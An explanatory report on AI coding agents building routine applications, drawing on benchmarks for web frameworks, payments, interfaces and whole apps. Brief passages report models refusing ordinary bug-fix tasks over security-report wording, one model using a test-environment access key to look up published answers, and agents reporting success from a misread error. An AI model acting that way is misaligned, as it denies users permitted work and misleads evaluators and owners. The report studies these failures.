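# Which software tasks AI can do reliably and which still need human judgement

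## What routine applications are made of, and what reliable means

AI coding agents are programs that write, run and correct software in response to a request in ordinary language. By 2026 they had become a common way to build web and mobile applications. Early that year Lovable, which turns a written description into a working application, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). Some of the people who build these applications have little programming experience and publish code that nobody has read.

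Whether that is sensible depends on what the application does and what "reliable" means. Most of these applications are web applications, which typically store records and let people view and change them. Deng and colleagues put 96% of the 9,041 open-source examples they collected in this category.

### One booking, from click to stored record

A typical routine application might let a small clinic's patients book online. It would have a calendar page, a patient login, a staff role for the receptionists, a table of appointments and a $20 deposit that patients pay when they book. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 100 application descriptions. The largest group, 45 of them, covers things that a person starting a business might build alone, such as a service for finding and reserving parking.

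When a patient, Ana, opens a clinic's calendar page, her web browser runs the front end, the part of the application on her own device. The front end does not hold the appointments, so it sends a request such as "list the free slots on 14 May" through an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of messages that a server accepts. The back end, the part that runs on the server and controls access to the data, looks in the database, which keeps the clinic's records in tables, with one row per appointment. The back end then returns the free times, and the page displays them.

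Ana picks 10:00 and logs in. The back end compares her password with the record it holds and, if they match, gives her browser a token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request. This is authentication, which establishes who a user is. Authorization determines what that user may see or do. For example, Ana may cancel her own appointment, while a receptionist may move anyone's. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined both words in much the same way. Applications can lack either one. Deng and colleagues found a published application whose login looked up the visitor's email address and let the visitor in without checking a password. A note in the code said to add the password check later.

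Now Ana's browser sends "create an appointment, 14 May, 10:00". The back end uses the token to identify her, confirms that she is allowed to book and that the slot is still free (another patient may have clicked in the same second), and writes a new row with the status "pending".

The deposit comes next, and it needs care because the front end runs on a machine that the clinic does not control. Tran and colleagues gave their models a recipe for payments through Stripe, a payment company. The back end opens a payment session, Ana types her card number on Stripe's own page, and Stripe returns her to the clinic's site with a session number. The back end then checks directly with Stripe that the money arrived before changing the row from "pending" to "confirmed". It does not accept a message from Ana's browser as proof of payment, since anyone could send one.

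Nearly everything else in the application is a variation on creating, reading, updating or deleting data, which programmers abbreviate to CRUD. Booking creates a database row, the calendar reads rows, rescheduling updates one and cancelling deletes one. The difficulty is mostly in the rules about who may perform each operation, and when.

If the clinic also wants a phone application, the back end and the database can stay as they are. The front end becomes a program that patients install, and the clinic no longer decides alone when to release it. Rork's *app review guide*, documentation from a company that sells an AI app builder, says that before an application enters Apple's store, Apple checks, among other things, that it works, does not crash and handles permissions and user data properly. New versions go through the same review. Apple's *App Review* page says that 90% of submissions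 are reviewed in less than a day, but a post on Apple's developer forum, *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), describes an ordinary update still in the queue after six days. The only figure for Google's store comes from another vendor. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) reports that Google publishes no target and warns some accounts of waits of seven days or more.

Phones also let the patient refuse access to the camera, the location or notifications, so the application has to work without that access. A corrected web page reaches every patient at the next reload, but a corrected phone application reaches Ana only after it passes review and she installs it. Until then, the back end has to support the old version.

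### Agents, harnesses and vibe coding

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and edits code in a loop. The software developer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, treats running the code as the defining part, because it lets the model detect failures. The mechanics, which he explains in *How coding agents work*, are fairly simple. A language model only produces text, so hidden instructions at the start of each session list the available tools and how to call them. When the model's text contains a call, such as a command to run or a page to open, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which keeps no memory between calls. For the clinic's calendar page, an agent would write the files, start the application, open it in a browser, hit an error message, edit a file and try again. In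 a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements: the loop, the tools, a way of choosing what the model sees, and control over what it does. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, separate two kinds of control: the sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, and the permission rules, which set the actions that need a person's approval. An agent in a working sandbox can still delete the clinic's appointments table if the table is also in the sandbox and no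 rule requires approval.

Test scores also depend on the harness, so a score describes a model and a harness together. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of 50 mobile programming tasks on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, a difference of only five tasks. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison on 169 tasks, where a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model.

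Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an agent and accepting the result without reading the code. Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for his practice of accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back in until they went away. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected to stretching the term to cover all programming with AI. He argued that a developer who reviews the code, tests it and can explain it to someone else is just developing software. It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer has done this. Deng and colleagues count an application as vibe-coded if AI wrote its first commit (a saved batch of changes) and at least 90% of all its commits and lines. This doesn't establish whether anyone read the code, but close reading seems unlikely when the median application has 8,254 lines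 and goes from first commit to last in about eight days.

### Counting successes

Suppose someone announces that an agent builds applications like the clinic's with 95% reliability. 95% of what?

Tran and colleagues show how much a model's measured reliability depends on the unit being scored. The smallest unit is a single check, such as "click Book and see a confirmation". Ten or so checks make up a workflow, roughly one feature used from start to finish, and a workflow passes if at least 90% of its checks succeed. This rule is a little generous because it gives a missing label the same weight as a missing payment. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 61.8%. Only 8.8% of the applications that the top five models built passed every workflow.

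Some invented numbers make the gap between features and applications clearer. Say the clinic's application has 20 features, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and success on one has no bearing on success on another. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an application has 20 features and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole application will be flawless about 36% of the time. At 99% per feature, that rises to 82%. Reaching 95% for the whole application would take about 99.7% per feature.

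The calculation is only a guide, because real failures are not independent. Features share foundations, so if the login breaks, everything behind it breaks too, and if the back end cannot reach the database, nothing works. Some applications are also harder than others, so their features tend to fail together. The results in *Vibe Code Bench* show this clustering. The top five models passed about 56% of workflows on average. Every application had at least six workflows, so if those passes had been independent, at most about 3% of applications would have been perfect and fewer than 1% would have scored zero. In fact 8.8% were perfect and 12.8% scored zero. Clustering raises the clinic's chance of a flawless application. With the invented numbers, that chance would lie between 36%, if failures were independent, and 95%, if they all fell in the same builds.

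Whether the first attempt has to succeed matters as much as the unit. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking under a company's refund policy, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B got 89% of the tasks right at least once, succeeded on 52% of single attempts and got 11% of the tasks right all 20 times. These tasks involve no programming, but *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three tries had to succeed rather than at least one.

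The Opus 5 figures also show that successes cluster by task. If every attempt at every task had the same 66.5% chance, the model would have got a task right 20 times running about three times in ten thousand. It did so on almost half of them, so there is a large group of tasks it can reliably do and another where the outcome is uncertain or bad. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of consistency in its definition of reliability, along with robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning that failures do limited harm. The definition borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering. The paper scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets full marks and one that succeeds half the time gets zero. This makes sense for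 the clinic, which can plan around an agent that never manages refunds far more easily than around one that manages them half the time.

Retries are useful when someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. If a calendar page shows the wrong month, the application's owner can see the mistake and ask the AI to try again. When a fault is invisible, or does damage before anyone notices it, the first attempt needs to be correct.

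### Working and being secure

The clinic's owner can easily test whether booking works by making an appointment and looking for it in the calendar. If she forgets to test and booking is broken, patients will phone to complain. It is harder to establish that one patient can't read another's appointments. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, an open textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a file that Alice can read and Lucifer cannot. The designer can check Alice's access by asking her, but to establish that Lucifer has none, the designer has to find and block every route to the file. Lucifer needs only one route, and he won't report it if he finds it.

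A few examples go a long way towards showing that software works when people use it as intended, but security depends on every input anyone could send, because none of them may cause something the owner forbids. For example, a visitor might edit the appointment number in a request to see whether a stranger's record comes back, which an ordinary patient would not do. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that errors opening a forbidden path stay hidden in normal use, because normal use does not include trying forbidden paths. They concluded that somebody has to inspect the protection code line by line, and that the code should therefore be small and should refuse access by default. Vibe coding leaves out this inspection, though some databases can enforce part of the protection through row-level security, rules that decide who may read or change each record.

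Percentages also mean less when software faces attackers. Bruce Schneier, in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, contrasts programs that must survive random errors with programs that face an intelligent adversary who wants them to fail at the worst possible time. An attacker who finds a flaw that ordinary patients would trigger once in a thousand visits can trigger it on every visit. Tran and colleagues state that passing their tests does not make an application secure, and they did not look for vulnerabilities.

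### Where a person comes in

Human judgement in software consists of three fairly concrete jobs: deciding what the software should do, checking that it does it, and accepting the risk that it does not.

A description of an application's features leaves some decisions open, such as whether a receptionist should see the reason for Ana's visit or only the time, and whether Ana gets her deposit back if she cancels the night before. An AI agent will write some answer into the code anyway, because the code has to do something. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose booking agents may look up a passenger by name but may not print the full passenger list, because the airline wants a police request for the list to reach the right level of management. Nobody could work out that rule from a description of a reservation system. It is an unstated policy, a rule the software must enforce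 although the request does not mention it. LibreTexts makes the general point that who may see what is a social and political question rather than a technical one.

Checking that an application works is a different task from checking that it is secure. The clinic's owner can check the calendar herself, but to check the access rules she needs someone who can read the back-end code, or at least someone who will deliberately try requests the rules should block. Willison's rule for software that other people will depend on is to commit only code he could explain to somebody else.

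A person still has to accept the risk of launching, because checking is never complete. LibreTexts gives three possible answers to whether a system is secure (yes, no, and don't know), and the last is the most common. Whoever launches the application is responsible for the remaining risk. This matters little for a habit tracker with one user, but for the clinic it means being responsible to patients whose medical appointments might leak. Willison advises anyone vibe coding for other people to ask a more experienced developer to look at the application before sharing it.

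## Interface code, framework tasks, payments and mobile apps

AI coding agents do best on small jobs with a clear end point, such as fixing one bug in an existing application or moving a payment page to a newer version. Companies and open-source projects now test agents on jobs like these, mostly by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees, on the finished code. Many of the jobs involve a framework, which is ready-made code that handles the common parts of an application, such as page addresses and database access. A programmer building a clinic's booking site, for example, would probably start from one.

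### New features and old documentation

Frameworks keep changing after the date when a model's training data ends. The documentation for Next.js, Vercel's web framework, warns that agents may rely on training data older than the version installed in a project.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes an experiment using tasks that need features new in Next.js 16, which were not in the models' training data. One of these features, `use cache`, marks results that the server may store and reuse. Another, `forbidden()`, shows visitors a "not permitted" page. Each task is a small, self-contained project with a written request and hidden checks, according to SourcePulse's *next-evals-oss*, a summary of the published code. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tasks.

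Vercel then packaged the documentation as a skill, a bundle of instructions and reference pages that an agent can choose to open. The score stayed at 53%, because the agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. Telling it to do so raised the score to 79%. But when told that it must open the skill first, the agent could write the right page and miss a change that the project's configuration also needed. Telling it to look round the project first fixed that. The agent passed everything when Vercel put a compressed index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the model receives at every step.

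Vercel varied only the documentation and how the agent got it, so the failures at 53% came from missing information. The suite was deliberately hard in this respect, though. An ordinary project uses many older features that the model already knows, so missing documentation would cause fewer failures there.

Next.js also keeps a running table of results, with and without the file. The older rows understate the models' results, because Next.js has added tasks since the spring and counts any task that a retired model never ran as a failure. The current percentages fit a suite of 28 tasks, and none of the spring models scores above 75%, which is what a perfect score on the earlier 21 tasks would give. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16 of those 21 tasks without the file and all 21 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 without it and all 21 with it, so missing documentation explains every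 failure by these two models. Kimi K2.5 passed five tasks without the file and 13 with it. It failed the other eight even with the answers more or less in front of it, which looks like a lack of skill.

The newest agents have mostly closed the gap. Five of the 16 on the current list, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, passed every task without the file. With the file, all 16 scored at least 93%. Either their training data now covers the new features or they have become better at looking things up, but the table doesn't show which.

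These scores are also generous, because Next.js counts a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% chance on each attempt would pass about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a similar test for another web framework, gives the first-try rate as well. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 100% overall and 97% on the first try, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97% and 84%.

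### Small fixes and feature tickets in Ruby on Rails

Ruby on Rails is a web framework with more than twenty years of public code, and many of its users believe that agents write Rails code well. The Rails Foundation wanted better evidence than anecdotes, so it commissioned the consultancy Evil Martians to produce some (Rails Foundation, *Agents on Rails*, 2026).

In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 small tasks in Writebook, an existing application for publishing books online. The requests read like bug reports, security findings or small feature requests from a user or colleague. Each task has a neat solution that uses one function built into Rails, but the request doesn't name that function. Every model works in the same minimal harness, with a single tool for running commands, and tries each task three times. The hidden tests check only how the application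 behaves, so an unorthodox solution can pass.

In the first round in August 2026, eight models solved six of the 21 tasks on every attempt. By 2 September, Kryukov and Petrov had tested 17 models, which succeeded on between 65% and 92% of their attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first, each succeeding on 58 of 63 attempts. The order near the top means little, because Kryukov and Petrov estimate the noise at about five points either way.

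Some failures were refusals, unrelated to programming ability. Claude Fable 5 refused a task worded like a security tester's report, and Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to repair a flaw that could send visitors to another site, apparently because of the bug report's wording. Fable 5.1 fixed every finding in the same tester's report. In the other failures, Fable 5 had usually edited the wrong files, while the GPT-5.6 models had mostly found the right files but made the wrong repair. Each model failed only a handful of times, so this difference is only a hint about where a reviewer should look.

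Documentation helped much less with Rails than with Next.js. Kryukov and Petrov gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model, the Rails guides and pointers to the relevant pages. Luna used the built-in functions more often, but its success rate barely changed. Letting it reason for longer raised the rate from 73% to about 86%, and an even higher setting raised it to 89%. Rails is old and widely used, so its guides probably contain little that a model has not already seen, and the difficulty is more often in working out what is wrong.

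A solution can pass every test and still leave the application's owner with extra code to maintain, as when a model writes a substitute for the intended Rails function. Pass rates don't measure this. Fable 5.1 used the intended function without prompting in 41% of its runs, the highest rate of any model tested, and wrote a substitute in most of the others.

The second stage is much harder. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave the models 20 feature tickets (requests for a complete new feature) in a different application called Fizzy. Each model again had three attempts per ticket. The models ran at their default reasoning effort and then at the highest setting available.

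| Model | 21 small tasks, default effort | 20 feature tickets, default effort | 20 feature tickets, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 18% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 0% | 27% |

GPT-6 Astra did best on the tickets, solving 35% at its default setting and 53% at its highest. Both the application and the size of the job changed between the stages, so size may not explain the whole drop. But a model that solves nine in ten small tasks but only a third of the tickets is not ready to handle feature requests without supervision.

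Extra effort helped some models far more than others. Luna's score rose from 0% to 27% at a total cost of $29. Fable 5.1 cost $1,146 at the highest setting, twice as much as at its default, and failed the same tickets on the same checks. More thinking helps an agent that stopped too early, as Luna did when it guessed after three minutes, but it seems to do little for one that has misunderstood the task. One model inflated its first score by using an access key in the test environment to search for the application's published code, so the testers blocked that route and ran the model again.

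### Connecting a payment system

The clinic's deposit depends on an integration with Stripe, and Stripe has tested whether agents can build one. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes 11 test environments, each with existing code and test keys that let an agent make payments without moving real money. Some tasks concern only the server, such as a data migration. Others also involve the page that customers see, and the agent has to buy something in a browser to finish. The remaining environments are sets of exercises on a single Stripe product. The graders run the finished software and, in some tasks, check Stripe's records for evidence such as a successful payment session.

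The agents did better than Stripe expected. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that involved both the server and the web page, and GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises. In one task, the agents replaced an older card form with Stripe's current checkout page and made a test purchase. In another, they looked at 20 finished checkout pages and worked out the requests that would have produced them, including the products, shipping charges and tax settings. They got more than 80% of the settings right. On one page, the best agent clicked on a drop-down menu to reveal its hidden options.

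Two kinds of failure stood out. In one, an agent filling in the checkout form accidentally selected the frame around it, so its typing no longer reached the fields. Refreshing the page would have fixed this, but the agent gave up. The other occurred when agents had to upgrade an application to a new version of Stripe's code library without changing what the application did. Some tested the result by looking up a customer who did not exist, and took the error Stripe returned as a sign that everything worked. A more successful run created test customers first and looked those up.

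The second failure is more worrying because an agent that mistakes an error message for success reports the job as finished, so the owner has no reason to check it again. An agent stuck in a form at least leaves the job visibly unfinished. The error did show that the request had reached Stripe, but not that a real customer's figures would come back correctly.

An average of 92% is also too low for business use, since Liang and Ho treat a mostly correct payment integration as a failure. The average covers only four tasks, and newer models have replaced both models tested.

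### Judging an interface

Hidden tests with one expected result can check whether a payment arrives, but they don't suit a request for "a simple page to track my reading", which has many acceptable answers. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the judgement a person makes on opening such a page. It uses 369 real requests from a service at the Chinese company Tencent where people compare AI-built pages. Half are no longer than 105 characters, and 63% are at least partly unspecified. Three AI models drafted a checklist for each request and human experts checked it, which produced 5,088 criteria covering functions, content and appearance. Each of 17 models then built one application per request.

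The evaluation starts by adding a counter to every statement of the application's JavaScript, the code that runs in the browser, to measure how much of the program has run. An AI agent then clicks through the application as a tester would, for up to 100 steps, without seeing the checklist. If three actions in a row reach no new code, a second model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try. The agent has to use the application because a feature can be present in the code but unreachable on the page, for instance behind a broken button, and a grader that only reads code would give credit for it.

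AI judges then score the recorded exploration in three ways.

- For looks, they examine up to five screenshots.
- For usability, they go through the whole record of clicks and responses, including the failures.
- For fit to requirements, they decide whether the application meets each criterion on the checklist, and must point to evidence from the exploration.

To judge looks and usability, one AI reviewer lists strengths, another lists defects, and a third checks both lists and gives a mark out of five. The third reviewer does this five times, and the benchmark drops the highest and lowest marks, averages the rest and multiplies by 20. Marks of 3, 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 would give about 77 out of 100. The overall ranking uses only how far each model scored above or below the average of the 17 models, so it shows which models are better than others but not whether their applications are good enough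 to publish.

Claude Opus 5 came first overall and in usability, GPT-5.6 Sol in looks, and Kimi K3 in fit to requirements. Models that make better-looking applications also tend to make more usable ones, with a correlation of 0.85 across models. The correlation across individual applications is only 0.36, so how good a single application looks is a weak indication of how well it works.

Liu and colleagues compared these scores with human preferences on 197 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair were built for the same request, and a person had already voted for one of them, with other annotators reviewing the vote. The application with the higher automated score was also the person's choice in 168 pairs (85.3%). Agreement was 74% where the two scores were closest and 98% (49 of 50) where they were far apart. In the one exception among those 50, the person preferred a polished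 application that crashed when used for its main purpose, while a plainer one that worked scored higher. For a clinic's booking page, the working application would clearly be the better choice, so disagreement with people doesn't always mean the scores are wrong.

The rankings also changed little when Liu and colleagues replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the 136 pairs of models, 130 kept the same order. But the average usability score rose from 60 to 76 with the new judge, so raw scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

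Of the 369 applications that Opus 5 built, nine failed to start, for reasons such as missing files. In 15 others, the exploring agent reached less than 70% of the functions, typically because of a blocking fault such as an error on the opening page. An owner would find these faults in the first minute. However, the test covers only the front end, so no calendar has to match a database, for example. It also covers only a single request with no follow-up, and Liu and colleagues describe the applications as still simple.

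### Phone applications

Mobile applications look much harder. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on Stripe's four combined tasks but solved at most 12% of the mobile tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite. The two sets differ in tasks and scoring, so the gap does not measure the difference between phones and the web. The mobile result is also old. In April, Opus 4.6 needed extra documentation to pass five of the 21 Next.js tasks, and Opus 5.5 now passes all 28 without it.

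Part of the gap probably exists because agents can check their work more easily on the web. A web application runs in any browser without installation, as Liu and colleagues point out, so an agent can open a page, click a button and read the error within seconds. To test a phone app, it has to build the app and run it on a phone or simulator. If the harness provides neither, the agent can't check whether the app works. App store review also delays fixes, so a success rate that is tolerable for a web page may be too low for a phone app.

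### Tasks cut to size

Before an agent starts on any of these tests, someone has picked a job small enough to grade, decided what counts as finished and written the checks. Liang and Ho compare the effort to building real software, because each environment had to be realistically complicated and still allow a clear verdict. For the clinic, this would mean someone had already decided what the booking system should do and how to check that it does, which are two of the three jobs that call for human judgement.

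Results were worse when the testers didn't clearly define when a task was finished. In one of the small Rails tasks, the agent has to erase a user's account, in the spirit of European privacy law, but the task has no clear stopping point. The eight models in the first round solved it in 8 of 24 attempts. With a request like this, an owner might want the user's published pages deleted along with the login, or might need to keep them because other people wrote parts of them.

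The tests used for grading can be wrong as well. Kryukov and colleagues discovered that their harness restored the application's old tests before grading. When a new feature correctly changed what the application did, an old test could fail and the run scored zero even though the feature was complete, so they regraded the whole second stage. Interfaces are also hard to test because a test writer has to write code that finds the right button on a page nobody has seen yet. In *The Agents on Rails Files*, Dementyev and Turner (2026) discuss agreeing on parts of the interface in advance to avoid this problem. This makes the test fairer but leaves the agent fewer design decisions.

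Scores fall again when the tasks come from companies' own code, where agents have to work out local rules that no public documentation explains. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers ten tasks from private codebases, including billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in September with 38.8%, compared with 92% on the small Rails tasks that month. Even on the Real-SWE tasks, the graders could recognise a correct result. But the clinic's owner wants an application that does not exist yet, and no one can grade it until she or someone she hires works out what it should do in each case.

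## Whole applications built from a written description

Before anyone can test whether an agent can build a whole application, someone has to make the owner's decisions and write them down. *Vibe Code Bench* does this for 100 applications. Its best score rose from 61.8% in March 2026 to 83.52% on 3 December, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2 under a stricter marking rule. Both scores depend heavily on what the agent receives at the start and how its work is marked.

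### From a one-page description to a running site

Tran and colleagues drew their ideas from consumer applications, startup proposals, consulting case studies and the internal tools that companies commonly need. GPT-5 drafted each description and the workflows to test it, and two product managers edited the drafts. The managers also checked the workflows line by line to ensure that every tested feature was either stated in the description or would be clear from it to a qualified engineer. Each description is less than a page long and avoids technical language.

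One example describes Zeeter, a small social network. Guests may browse public posts but not write any. Members may publish posts of up to 280 characters, follow each other, like and comment, and may edit or delete only their own posts. The description is deliberately much more precise than what most people would type into an app builder. Krishnan (2025), one of the benchmark's creators at the company Vals AI, explains in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that independent developers should be able to pass every test from the description alone.

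The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own terminal and browser. Several services are already running there. Supabase, a ready-made back end, provides the database, login system and file storage. Stripe runs in test mode, and a dummy mail server catches any email the application sends. A file holds the keys for all of these, so the agent never has to open an account or choose a supplier.

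The agent also receives several pages of instructions. They specify the programming tools, give advice on row-level security and tell the agent to test its work. They also forbid it to ask the user anything and say that the deployment needn't be production-ready. Krishnan's team tuned these instructions by running models on a few descriptions and watching where they failed, and stopped when every leading model could build a minimal application that used each service once. Someone using a plain coding agent wouldn't have that help, though commercial app builders supply similar help.

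Each model has up to five hours to build each application. Krishnan's team added a warning 30 minutes before the end because some models were still adding features when time ran out and had no application that would start. The limit matters less now that Fable 5.2 takes about 41 minutes on average.

A browser agent then tests the application, opening a fresh browser session for each workflow and working through the steps by pointing, clicking and typing. An application that doesn't start fails every workflow. In one Zeeter workflow, the agent signs up as a first member, publishes a post and signs out. It then signs up as a second member, follows the first, and checks that the post appears in the second member's feed. It signs back in as the first member and looks for a notification about the new follower. The agent marks each of the workflow's eleven steps as passed or failed.

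Krishnan's team first tried more conventional tests and had the same problem as the Rails testers, because such tests have to name parts of an application that doesn't exist yet. The team chose not to specify the names in advance, since no real user would write a request like that. Testing by hand was too slow and expensive. The browser agent is also expensive, at $10 to $20 per application, which is often more than the application cost to build.

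### How often the browser agent agrees with people

An AI tester can miss a button that works, or accept a page that doesn't. Tran and colleagues therefore had people repeat the AI tester's work on 18 applications, which three models had built from six descriptions. Two reviewers from a group of three tested each application by hand, without seeing the code or knowing which model had written it. The reviewers had 1,401 steps to mark.

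The human reviewers agreed with each other on 89% to 94% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official marker in the March results, agreed with them on 86.4% on average, so it was a slightly worse reviewer than a person. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-5.2 must have erred consistently in some direction. It cost 9 cents per workflow, against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with people about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but a ranking based on GPT-5.2's marks would have had little meaning.

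Some of the disagreement comes from human error. Krishnan noticed that the browser agent was often more persistent than the human testers and found working features they had given up on.

Rebuilding an application from the same description changes its score much more than marking it again does. Tran and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 mark one set of finished applications five times and compared the spread in scores with the spread across five fresh builds from the same descriptions. Building accounted for between 74% and 93% of the variation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the set of applications kept for re-marking averaged 38%, while its five fresh builds averaged 19%. One impressive or disappointing result from an app builder is therefore weaker evidence of its ability than it seems.

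Imperfect agreement also explains why the original pass mark was 90% of a workflow's steps. Krishnan writes that the team chose that figure because human testers agreed with each other at about that rate. A workflow in the scored half of the benchmark has about eleven steps, so at 86% agreement the marker and a person would differ on one or two of them.

### From 62% to 94%, then 84%

The published scores come from the 50 descriptions, out of 100, that are held back for testing. On 11 November 2026, Tran and colleagues' leaderboard ranked Fable 5.2 first under the 90% rule, with 93.77%. GPT-5.3-Codex still had its 61.77% from March, so the two scores are directly comparable.

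| Model | Workflows passed (90% rule) | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | $6.66 | 49 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | $26.88 | 76 min |
| Muse Ember | 83.7% | $0.05 | 3 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 87.7% | $0.58 | 16 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 min |

Sonnet 4.5 was a current model when the benchmark came out in November 2025. A year later, a model that costs five cents per application passes almost four times as many workflows as Sonnet 4.5 did. The improvement among the cheapest models is arguably the bigger change for someone like the clinic's owner. At that price she could have ten versions built and keep the best, though she would still need a way to tell which one that was.

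The harness affected scores here too. GPT-5.5 scored 70% in OpenHands, the open-source harness the benchmark uses by default, and 58% in OpenAI's Codex, where it cost about a fifth as much and took about a third as long. Opus 4.8 scored five points lower in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenHands. Scores may be lower in the commercial harnesses because they stop sooner.

On 23 November, Tran and colleagues regraded the applications, requiring a workflow to succeed at every step and adding a second judge model. The best score on 3 December was 83.52%. Fable 5.2's score fell by ten points entirely because of the new marking, since the applications had not changed. The stricter requirement and the second judge were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

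The old rule was stricter on short workflows than it sounds. One failure in nine steps gives 89%, which is below the bar, so only workflows with ten or more steps could pass with a failed step. Three of Zeeter's ten workflows are that long, and the other seven already had to complete every step.

The new rule is closer to what an owner cares about, because a booking that goes through nine steps and fails at the tenth is a failed booking. But it also means that a small detail or a marker's mistake can fail a whole workflow. One Zeeter workflow requires a confirmation message after a member saves a profile, though the description never asks for one. Most developers would add the message, but an application that saves the profile correctly without showing it fails the workflow.

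The 83.52% figure is the share of workflows that passed in each application, averaged across 50 applications, not the share of applications that work. In principle, the same average could come from a set where every application fails one or two workflows, or from one where five in six are perfect and the rest fail completely. With nine or ten workflows each, somewhat under 20% of applications would be flawless if failures were independent, but the clustering in the March results suggests that the real share is higher. In November, the top model still produced a few applications with very low scores.

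### Where the builds go wrong

For the March results, Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows of all 16 models by cause, leaving out applications that never started.

| Cause | Share of failed workflows |
|---|---|
| A feature in the description was missing | 46.7% |
| Sign-up, login or user roles did not work | 20.4% |
| The application blocked an action it should have allowed | 14.8% |
| A page or control was missing or unreachable | 6.0% |
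| Wrong data or faulty back-end logic | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

Nearly half of the failures are omissions, such as a missing waiting list that the owner asked for. These are the easiest failures for an owner to spot. The second and third causes both concern identity and permission. The third usually comes from a row-level security rule that is too strict, so members can't save their own records. A rule that is too loose would rarely show up in this table, because nothing stops working when a stranger can read everyone's records.

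GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on applications that needed outside services, passing 71% of workflows in those that needed neither payments nor email and 30% in those that needed both. Only seven applications needed both, and they may be harder in other ways too. The clinic's site would join that group once it emailed patients a receipt. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four of Stripe's own tasks but scored 21% on *Vibe Code Bench*. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but connecting Stripe to an application seems to be a much smaller job than building the application.

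Scores also fell as the intended user changed from one person to an organisation. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of workflows in applications for personal use, 63% in those a founder might build alone and 49% in internal business tools, which often have several user roles. AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, a smaller test from December 2025, showed the same weakness. Two developers checked by hand how well ten tools built six applications, and the best tool, Orchids, delivered 76.8% of the required features. The scores use each tool's best run out of three, so a first attempt would have scored lower. A hospital dashboard with several staff roles and live bed counts averaged 27.6% across the tools, against 65.4% for a financial dashboard. In one application the page flipped between two roles' home screens every half second, whichever role the user had chosen. All the models in that test are now old, so its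 scores are a poor guide to current tools.

Other failures had more to do with the test environment. Weaker models spent many turns installing packages or passing the database's address to the front end, and some submitted with plenty of time left. A commercial app builder handles much of the installation, so its users would see fewer installation failures.

Models that tested their own work more tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the number of times a model used its browser per application had a correlation of 0.72 with its score, and the correlation was the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for time spent. The number of code edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09). GPT-5.2 used the browser about 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex, from the same family, used it about nine times and scored 37.9%.

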